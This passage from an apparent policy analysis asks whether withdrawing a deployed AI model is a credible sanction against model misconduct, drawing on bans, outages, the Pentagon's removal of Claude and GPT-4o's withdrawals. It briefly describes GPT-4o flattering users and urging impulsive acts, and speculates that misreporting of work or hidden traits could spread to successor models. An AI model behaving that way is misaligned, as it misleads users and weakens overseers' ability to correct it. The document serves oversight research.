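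On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so the ban is weak evidence about the effects of withdrawing a model today. Three analyses of programmers on GitHub reached different results, which shows how much estimates of the ban's effects can depend on what researchers measure.

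In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with those in Austria and France. They reported that, among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program for others to download) fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. That was a drop of 1.2 percentage points from a typical 2.4%. Their broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant effect on any measure.

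The same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and mainly measures whether a programmer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. The economists found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, though programmers resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests known as issues. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its mistakes.

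In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected that a few days is too short, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%.

| Analysis | Period compared | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two business days before and after | Publishing a release | Down about 50%, then recovery |
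| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days before and after | Any productive work that day | No significant change |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Eight weeks before, four weeks of ban, four weeks after | New projects, saved changes and proposed changes | Down 6.4% |

The 50% and the null result conflict less than they seem to, since the 2023 paper also found no significant change in general activity. Publishing a release is the last step in a piece of work, and a programmer can easily put it off for two days while finding a way round a ban. The 6.4% is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper. It may reflect losses that build up over weeks, but the two papers also differ on beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity gained most from ChatGPT.

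All three analyses measured the loss of one product while similar ones were available. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Italians could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard. A jump in searches for tools that hide a user's location suggests that many also got round the ban. Even so, Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their routine and that the ban would make them less competitive. Neither the 2023 paper nor its 2024 replacement found a significant change in programmers' general activity in the first week, so an official who relied on those complaints might have overestimated the effect on their work.

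The ban affected financial analysts as well as programmers. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones.

### Evidence from outages

Outages come without warning and for reasons unrelated to users' work, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to study the US stock market. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that they found eight outages during trading hours in 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level, starting about half an hour after an outage began. The delay suggests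 that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall in trading is not necessarily a loss, because a trade made two hours late may cost nobody anything.

Wu's study of 2025 and 2026 separates writing software from using it. It examined people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record of transactions) that records both when a trader releases a new program and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. Two days later it was at 66%, and on the third day it appeared to rebound. The estimated loss over the four days was about 15%, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. Traders had only delayed some of the missing releases.

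Trading programs already in use kept running during outages at any of the 17 AI developers that Wu tracked. The most common type of automated trade ran at 99% of its normal rate. Another type, in which programs seize the collateral of borrowers whose loans have gone bad, was much rarer during outages, but the timing did not suggest that the outages were the cause, and Wu did not explain the shortfall. The programs could keep running because they did not query an AI model while trading, which would have been too slow.

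A model that helps to write software is much easier to withdraw at short notice than one that the software relies on every time it runs. A help line that sends each call to a model would stop immediately. Software that a model only helped to write would keep running, and problems would appear later, when it needed a repair and nobody on the staff understood it. An eight-hour outage is too short to reveal those problems.

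Outages are becoming more common. Ookla, a company that tracks internet services, counted the days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with leading AI apps. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Frequent failures might lead customers to keep an alternative ready, which would make a later withdrawal less disruptive.

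### Going without AI, and going without one model

A few studies have asked people to do without AI for longer. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four working days and kept diaries. They put off some tasks, abandoned others, and accepted a lower standard in others. Several underestimated how long their work would take, and one worked overtime to keep up. Some also found that they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. The study was too small to estimate the size of the loss, and it probably missed the worst cases. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week.

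METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the same problem on a larger scale. It paid 57 experienced programmers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other programmers declined to take part, though the pay was also lower than the $150 an hour METR had offered in an earlier study. METR concluded that its estimates of the time AI saved, 18% for programmers from the earlier study and 4% for new recruits, were unreliable and probably too low. The refusals suggest that experiments of this kind leave out the people and tasks that withdrawing AI would affect most.

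Losing one model can disrupt work far less than losing AI altogether. In June 2026, a US directive forced Anthropic to disable two models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had been using Fable 5. While it was available, they credited it in 82% of their proposed code changes. During the suspension, that share fell below 1%, and they credited an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 75% of their proposals.

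The programmers' work barely changed when Fable 5 was suspended. The share of proposals that made it into a project within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also made about as many proposals a day during the suspension (5.0) as before Fable 5 came out (4.8). When access returned, they credited Fable 5 in only 27% of their proposals.

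Hua's result probably understates the cost of withdrawing an established model. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so its users had no time to build anything around it or forget how to work without it. The measure also left little room to detect the value of a better model, because programmers in the sample approved 95% of their own proposals, and more than nine in ten proposals went through even before Fable 5 existed. The study does establish that people can lose almost nothing by switching when they have only just adopted a model and a close substitute from the same company is available at once.

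Counts of activity can mislead in the other direction. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data on more than 100,000 programmers, found that coding agents working on their own raised the number of saved changes to code by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. An overseer who used saved changes to measure the loss from a withdrawal would greatly overestimate it.

### Wide use and deep deployment

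AI is widely used. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most Danish employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbot initiatives. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public AI projects and found that at least 17% of proposed code changes showed traces of AI by mid-2026. According to METR, one coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of all saved changes on GitHub in early 2026.

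*Deep deployment* is use so built into work, software and services that they cannot run normally without the model. A model can be widely used without being deeply deployed. A million office workers who ask a chatbot to polish their emails would add a million users to a survey, but nearly all of them could write their own emails tomorrow. An engineer who connects a model to a hospital's system for sorting emergency calls would add only one user, yet withdrawing the model could do more damage through that connection than through all the emails.

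The Danish study shows that AI use can spread widely without large economic effects. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers and employers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an effect of more than 2% on either. But they also found that employers were reorganising tasks around AI and creating new ones, so withdrawing it could still cause economic harm. A worker's pay and hours can stay the same while the worker comes to depend on a model for most of their output.

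Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers who adopted AI coding agents completed about 24% more code changes. This is a better sign of what the company would lose than the number of adopters, but it measures the gain from starting to use the agents. The loss from stopping could be smaller if engineers had learned from the agents, or larger if they had stopped practising or had taken on more software than they could maintain without them.

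### What would have to be measured

To estimate C for a particular model, an overseer would first need to know which services use it while they run, including those whose owners bought it through a supplier. For each service, the overseer would need to know how much would be lost per day without the model, how much time and money it would take to move to a named alternative, how good the work would be after the move, and whether the staff could still do the job themselves. Adding up the customers' estimates would give too low a total if they all planned to move to the same alternative and it could not serve them all at once. The total would be too high if it included the developer's lost revenue without subtracting what competitors gained.

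Studies so far measure parts of this cost for a few groups, mostly programmers and investors, who can usually postpone their work or do it another way. None measures the cost of a lasting withdrawal for a hospital, a bank or a help line that consults a model all day. Such an organisation could learn its own cost by switching the model off for a planned week, timing the move to its fallback and checking the results. Until enough organisations do this, overseers will have to rely largely on estimates from developers and customers, who have reasons to make the cost look high.

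## What happened when models in wide use were withdrawn?

Since 2025, developers and governments have withdrawn several AI models that many people were using. Each withdrawal partly tests what developers and customers say about their dependence, because users then had to manage without the model. The earliest well-known withdrawals, of Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and Meta's Galactica in 2022, show little about dependence because they came within days of release.

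The hardest case so far is the US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. The department had built the model into classified work, many of its staff did not want to give it up, and the removal took about seven months.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for running a model on classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate on those networks until early 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But it could not use a rival's model for classified work until it had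 approved that model for classified networks.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that Claude was "extensively deployed" across the department for uses including intelligence analysis and simulation. Staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write software. Palantir, a defence software company, ran Claude inside its Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

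Claude's role was narrower than this list suggests. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used it more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Removing it would slow down people who used it to analyse data, plan operations or write code.

### The order to remove it

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, while the Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for anything the law permits. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said in mid-February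 that the Pentagon was considering ending the relationship.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave his own department up to six months to do so. He also ordered it to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter's wording covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

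On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that contractors had the same deadline to remove the products from their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she would consider them only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", and units requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

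Such an exemption makes an order easier to carry out, but it leaves the model in use where people depend on it most. A dangerous fault in the model might matter most in those same uses.

### Delay and resistance

Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that, within days of the blacklisting, a partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures said ten of the firm's companies were already replacing Claude in their defence work.

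The Pentagon's own staff were slower to replace Claude. In a March story that Air Force Times republished, Reuters quoted officials and contractors who thought Claude was better than the alternatives and did not want to lose it. One technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff had gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

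Many also expected the ban to be temporary. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Waiting was reasonable for anyone who expected a settlement soon, but if enough staff wait, the removal falls behind schedule, and a settlement may look more attractive to the officials who ordered it.

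Government officials made conflicting statements about Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a day after those remarks appeared, the Pentagon's Emil Michael announced that the company was still a designated risk. Theoretical models of threats usually treat an overseer as one player with one set of incentives, but here staff had to guess which part of the government would prevail.

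The resistance Reuters described stopped short of open refusal. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". The Pentagon could order its own employees to give up the model, but a regulator withdrawing a model from banks and hospitals would face independent organisations that could go to court or lobby ministers.

### How long replacement took

Installing another model was the quickest part of replacing Claude, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple. The department then had to review the new model's security, reconnect it to each piece of software and retrain the people who used it. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months.

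Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said it could take months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic tools that US forces were using in Iran.

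Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's first memo moved the deadline to 2 September. In a second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), Davies restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The two memos were almost identical, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A court had temporarily blocked that designation a week earlier, which may explain both the new memo and the new wording. If so, the extra four weeks were due more to the lawsuit than to the difficulty of removing Claude.

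On 10 September Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the remark in connection with classified systems. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or workloads. If staff had left the most difficult systems until last, the remaining 10% could have required much more than a tenth of the work.

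The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026) wrote in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of that report, that the removal came about two months later than planned because Claude was part of several systems. The headline of *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Qué!, referred to a month's delay that nobody had explained. The BBC's report came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline, which the Pentagon had extended, but only six days after the final one. The length of the delay therefore depends on which deadline one uses.

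By either count, the whole removal took at most 220 days, or a little over seven months, well short of the 12 to 18 months that Saunders thought possible for a single system. The department may have hurried its security reviews, or the reviews may have been easier than he expected. One wrong forecast doesn't show that customers generally exaggerate the difficulty, but an official who relied on this one would have overestimated it.

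### The disagreement over Maven

Accounts differ on how hard it was to remove Claude from Maven. In March two people familiar with the system told Reuters that Palantir had used Claude Code to build a number of its prompts and workflows. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In September Michael said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

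All of these accounts could be true if Palantir did the rebuilding in the spring and early summer. But the officials and executives had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar said the ability to switch between models had driven Palantir's commercial growth. Many of the people who spoke to Reuters preferred Claude and had reason to make the change sound hard. An outsider would need Palantir's work records, or a comparison of Maven's results before and after the change, to judge between them.

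"No operational impact" is also a narrow claim. Military operations could have continued as before while analysts and programmers spent more hours supporting them.

### What the removal cost

Neither Michael nor Sankar put a figure on the disruption, which included months of certification and rebuilding work and the loss of agents and workflows that staff had made for themselves. Kahn expected another problem after the change. People who have used a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

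Some users may have gained, however. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and with openly published ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Six months earlier, in March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since the models changed in between.

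Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT, alongside Google's Gemini, to GenAI.mil, its portal for everyday unclassified work. In September an official who paid for Claude at home said that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, which could not run agents or connect to email, rather than the models on it, so the comparison does not measure what the department lost by giving up Claude.

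Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, regardless of the dispute. If a second model had already been running on the classified networks in February, much of the seven months' work would have been unnecessary.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic challenged its two designations in separate courts because the government had made them under different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the related orders. The judge left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials then asked that court to reconsider, as Vincent (2026) reported in October for the news site DefenseScoop. The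 August ruling suggests that even if the Pentagon had lost both cases, it could have removed Claude, since a customer may choose its supplier.

### A threat that was carried out but did not deter

In Thompson's sanctions game, a target gives in if it believes the threat, because it would rather comply than suffer the penalty. Anthropic knew in February that the Pentagon might cut it off, and it still refused. It may have doubted that the Pentagon would give up a tool it was using in military operations. Or it may have believed the threat and cared more about its two restrictions than about a contract worth at most $200 million. In that case the penalty was too small to change its mind, which is a different problem from an empty threat.

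The Pentagon may have gained credibility with other suppliers by accepting the disruption. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but after a backlash from the public and its own staff, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Removing Claude evidently did not stop OpenAI from asking for similar terms.

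### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three months into the Pentagon's phase-out, another part of the US government forced a much faster withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department, concerned about the models' security safeguards, used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw them. Anthropic objected but complied without a phase-out, and began to restore the models on 1 July.

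The hundreds of millions of people Anthropic mentioned in its objection had only three days to come to depend on the model. The programmers in Hua's study went back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with little effect on their output.

Nobody outside the negotiations could be sure how long the suspension would last, but the uncertainty did little harm. Most users of Fable 5 had to do little more than choose an older model from the same company, which they could do on the first day. They could switch back on the nineteenth day.

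In September Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had issued the June order, said that Anthropic had "done what we asked". If he meant that order, the department got what it wanted with a withdrawal that lasted 19 days and did little measurable harm to users. The Pentagon's removal of Claude lasted far longer and disrupted far more work, but Anthropic kept both of its restrictions.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how the reaction to a withdrawal can change over time. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. It later withdrew the model or a version of it three times.

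On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI first edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other signals that had limited flattery. Some testers had found the model's manner slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the formal tests and a trial with users had gone well.

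This is the clearest example of a developer withdrawing a heavily used model because of how the model behaved. The withdrawal was also easy, because the previous version had been in use only days before and almost nobody had had time to rely on the new one.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users objected, and some said they missed the older model's warmth as they would miss a friend's. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and within a week it was back on the menu for all of them.

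Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own software kept access to it in August, because OpenAI continued to offer it through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. The protest came from people who used GPT-4o in a chat window and could have switched to GPT-5 there. Their attachment to GPT-4o was enough to reverse the decision, as Sourbut's essay would suggest. But OpenAI had little reason to refuse them, because it was simplifying its menu of models, not correcting a fault. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to complaints if it had thought the model dangerous.

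On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The API was again unaffected.

The 0.1% figure understates the remaining attachment to GPT-4o, because most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did not pay and could not choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, most subscribers had moved to newer models within six months, while GPT-4o was still available, so its final removal affected far fewer people than the first attempt.

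By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. But OpenAI gave low use as its reason for retiring the model, so the case does not clearly show a developer withdrawing an established model because of the harm it did.

### The cases side by side

| Withdrawal | Who ordered it, and why | How embedded | Notice | Replacement | Known cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
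| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI; it flattered users | Very wide use, but three days old | None | Previous version | Slight | Complete in about a day |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI; GPT-5 had replaced it | Over a year of daily use; some emotional attachment | None | GPT-5 | Distress and complaints | Reversed for paying users within a week |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI; low use | 0.1% of users a day | About two weeks | Newer GPT-5 models | Further complaints | Carried out |
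| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth; Anthropic refused two military uses | Classified networks, Maven, coding | Six months, then extended | Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia | Months of rebuilding and recertification; no total | Carried out by early October |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department; security safeguards | Wide reach, but three days old | None | Older Claude models | No significant loss of output among programmers Hua studied | Carried out, then lifted after 19 days |

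Dependence affected how quickly these withdrawals happened more than whether they happened. Anthropic and OpenAI removed newly released models within about a day, whereas the Pentagon took seven months to remove one that its staff had built into their work. The only decision reversed was OpenAI's in August 2025, when the company had the least at stake. The Pentagon persisted even though its staff were delaying and its forces were using Claude in a war.

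This counts against a strong version of premise 3, that overseers will never give up a model once people depend on it heavily. It is compatible with a weaker version, that they will do so only when they have an unusually strong reason. Hegseth had publicly committed to the removal, and backing down would have meant accepting a supplier's limits on what the military could do. An auditor's report of falsified records might give a minister less reason to accept months of disruption.

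When a model is withdrawn to correct a fault, a slow phase-out allows more harm. Suppose a faulty model would otherwise do harm at a steady rate for two years. If everyone keeps using it throughout a seven-month phase-out, the withdrawal prevents 17 of the 24 months of harm, or 71%. If use falls steadily over the seven months, it prevents about 85%. A phase-out also gives customers time to prepare, which reduces the withdrawal cost. It is better for the overseer than an immediate withdrawal only if this reduction exceeds the value of the harm done during the phase-out.

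### Why these cases are a limited test

Neither of the government's orders was a response to deliberate misconduct by a model. The Pentagon objected to the terms on which a company supplied Claude, and the Commerce Department was concerned about the safeguards on two new models. OpenAI did correct a model's flattery in April 2025, but that behaviour was an accident of training. An overseer that catches a widely used model deceiving its users might be more willing to act than the Pentagon was, because the danger would be greater. It might also be less willing, because the evidence would probably be disputed and the developer would offer to repair the model while it stayed in service.

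The cases are also a biased sample, because a withdrawal makes news and a decision not to withdraw usually does not. If a developer found a fault in a model last year, estimated the disruption and quietly left the model running, outsiders may never learn of it. The cases therefore show that overseers sometimes withdraw a model, but not how often they decide against it.

The Pentagon was also an unusual overseer because it was the customer. The officials who decided to remove Claude controlled the budget for replacing it and could give orders to the people who used it. A regulator that withdrew a model from an entire economy would impose most of the cost on organisations that had not agreed to the decision and might have no staff free to replace the model.

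In every case, users also had an alternative. ChatGPT's users had an earlier version or a newer model, and Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8. The Pentagon had at least three rival companies ready to supply it, but still needed seven months to replace Claude with their models.

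## Do substitutes and smaller penalties keep the threat credible?

The Pentagon could give up Claude because other companies sold models that did similar work. This suggests a serious objection to the argument that dependence weakens the threat of withdrawal. How much an overseer loses by withdrawing a model depends on how much better it is than the next option, not on how useful it is, so people who couldn't manage without AI might still manage easily without any particular model. With several close rivals, older versions in reserve and new releases every few months, an overseer could withdraw one model and lose little, and the threat to do so would stay credible.

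### What a substitute saves

Suppose a model is worth 100 a year to its customers, a rival company's *substitute* is worth 95, and switching costs 3. Withdrawal then costs the customers 8 in the first year (5 in lost quality and 3 for the switch) and 5 in each later year until the rival catches up. Without a substitute, it costs them 100 in the first year alone. An overseer who expected withdrawal to bring benefits worth 20 would withdraw the model if the substitute existed and otherwise leave it in service.

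Greater dependence still increases the loss from withdrawing a model, but by much less when a close substitute exists. If the model becomes ten times as valuable and the rival's is still 95% as good, the yearly loss from lower quality rises from 5 to 50, compared with a rise from 100 to 1,000 without any substitute.

The figure of 8 assumes that customers can switch models immediately. If they first spend three months without a model, they lose 25 during those months, 3.75 over the rest of the year and 3 from switching, or about 32 in all. A short delay can therefore matter more than the difference in quality between the models.

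### How close the substitutes are

Buyers often pay much more for a slightly better model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, handled roughly 80% of the traffic. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well.

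The paper treats this as evidence of switching costs, but switching is easy on OpenRouter, so many buyers probably thought the better performance was worth the price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, concludes that many users will pay extra for quality, capability or stability. A substitute with 90% of the score may therefore have much less than 90% of the value. The gap should be smaller when a rival's closed model can take over.

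Large companies seldom leave an AI provider. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies tended to add providers without dropping the old ones. This supports the objection that substitutes keep the threat credible, because a company that already uses two providers has a substitute partly installed.

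Some costs of switching providers are smaller than they look. Providers charge less to reread a long conversation that they have recently processed and stored. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports that sending a history of 200,000 tokens to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one. But the customer pays that price only on the first request, because the new provider then has a stored copy too.

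The work needed to change the software varies more. Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *When the Model Retires*. The median change was tiny for programs that only sent prompts, but more than a hundred times as large for programs built on a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular job).

| Type of program | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
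|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Runs an agent or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

These figures leave out time spent on testing, and many programmers may have tested little. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned a set of tests.

Kim estimated that even with a substitute on sale, programmers made 82% of replacements after the old model had shut down, with a median delay of 39 days. Not all of these programs had stopped working, since some were no longer in active use. Longer notice made a large difference, with 89% of changes late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days but only 13% late when OpenAI gave a year for one service. An overseer that withdraws a model for misconduct may be unable to give a year's notice, so the disruption could be much worse than in a planned retirement.

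### Replacement that would happen anyway

Developers already retire models often. Kim cites estimates that a model's typical life has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. This shows that customers can cope with losing a model, but routine retirement doesn't work as a sanction, because a penalty deters misconduct only if misconduct makes the penalty more likely.

Frequent retirement also shrinks the developer's penalty for withdrawing a model. Suppose a model earns its developer 10 a month and will retire in a year however it behaves. Withdrawing it today costs the developer 120, but withdrawing it with two months left costs 20, or almost nothing if the customers move to the developer's next model. Most customers do stay. In Kim's study, only 8% of the programmers who named their new model had moved to a different company.

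Withdrawal therefore does little harm to anyone, including the company at fault, when that company also supplies the substitute. A rival's substitute may cost customers slightly more, but it takes revenue from the company at fault. To deter that company, a regulator might have to bar its substitute as well until it shows that it has repaired the fault.

The successor may have the same fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. While training the models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The habit spread to answers given without that personality, and examples of it ended up in the data used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the cause only after that training had begun, so the new model had the habit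 too. A more serious fault, such as a tendency to misreport work, might spread in the same way.

Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a small model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the result, and repeated the process. In all three trials, the tenth model in the chain still showed the preference. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such hidden transfer to LoRA, an inexpensive method that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur when a developer trains all of a model's weights.

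### When rivals share the fault

Companies use similar data and methods, so a rival's model can have the same fault even if it wasn't derived from the first model. Suppose withdrawing the model in the first example costs 8 and would prevent harm worth 12 if the substitute lacked the fault. Withdrawal is then worthwhile. If the substitute has the same fault and does half as much harm, withdrawal prevents only 6 and is no longer worthwhile. The overseer could withdraw both models, but customers would then have no substitute and the cost would return to 100.

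The substitution objection is therefore hard to sustain for *class-wide withdrawal*, the withdrawal of many or all comparable models because they share a fault. Bank regulators have a similar problem when many banks are in trouble at once.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models from different companies. Customers who lose a leading model will usually want another leading model, and that replacement is the most likely kind to repeat the first one's mistakes.

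For some tasks, no available substitute would help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). All models also failed on the same 7.9% of coding tasks and the same 12.7% of science questions that required a written answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Together, the nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. But Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

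A good substitute can also exist without anyone knowing which model it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

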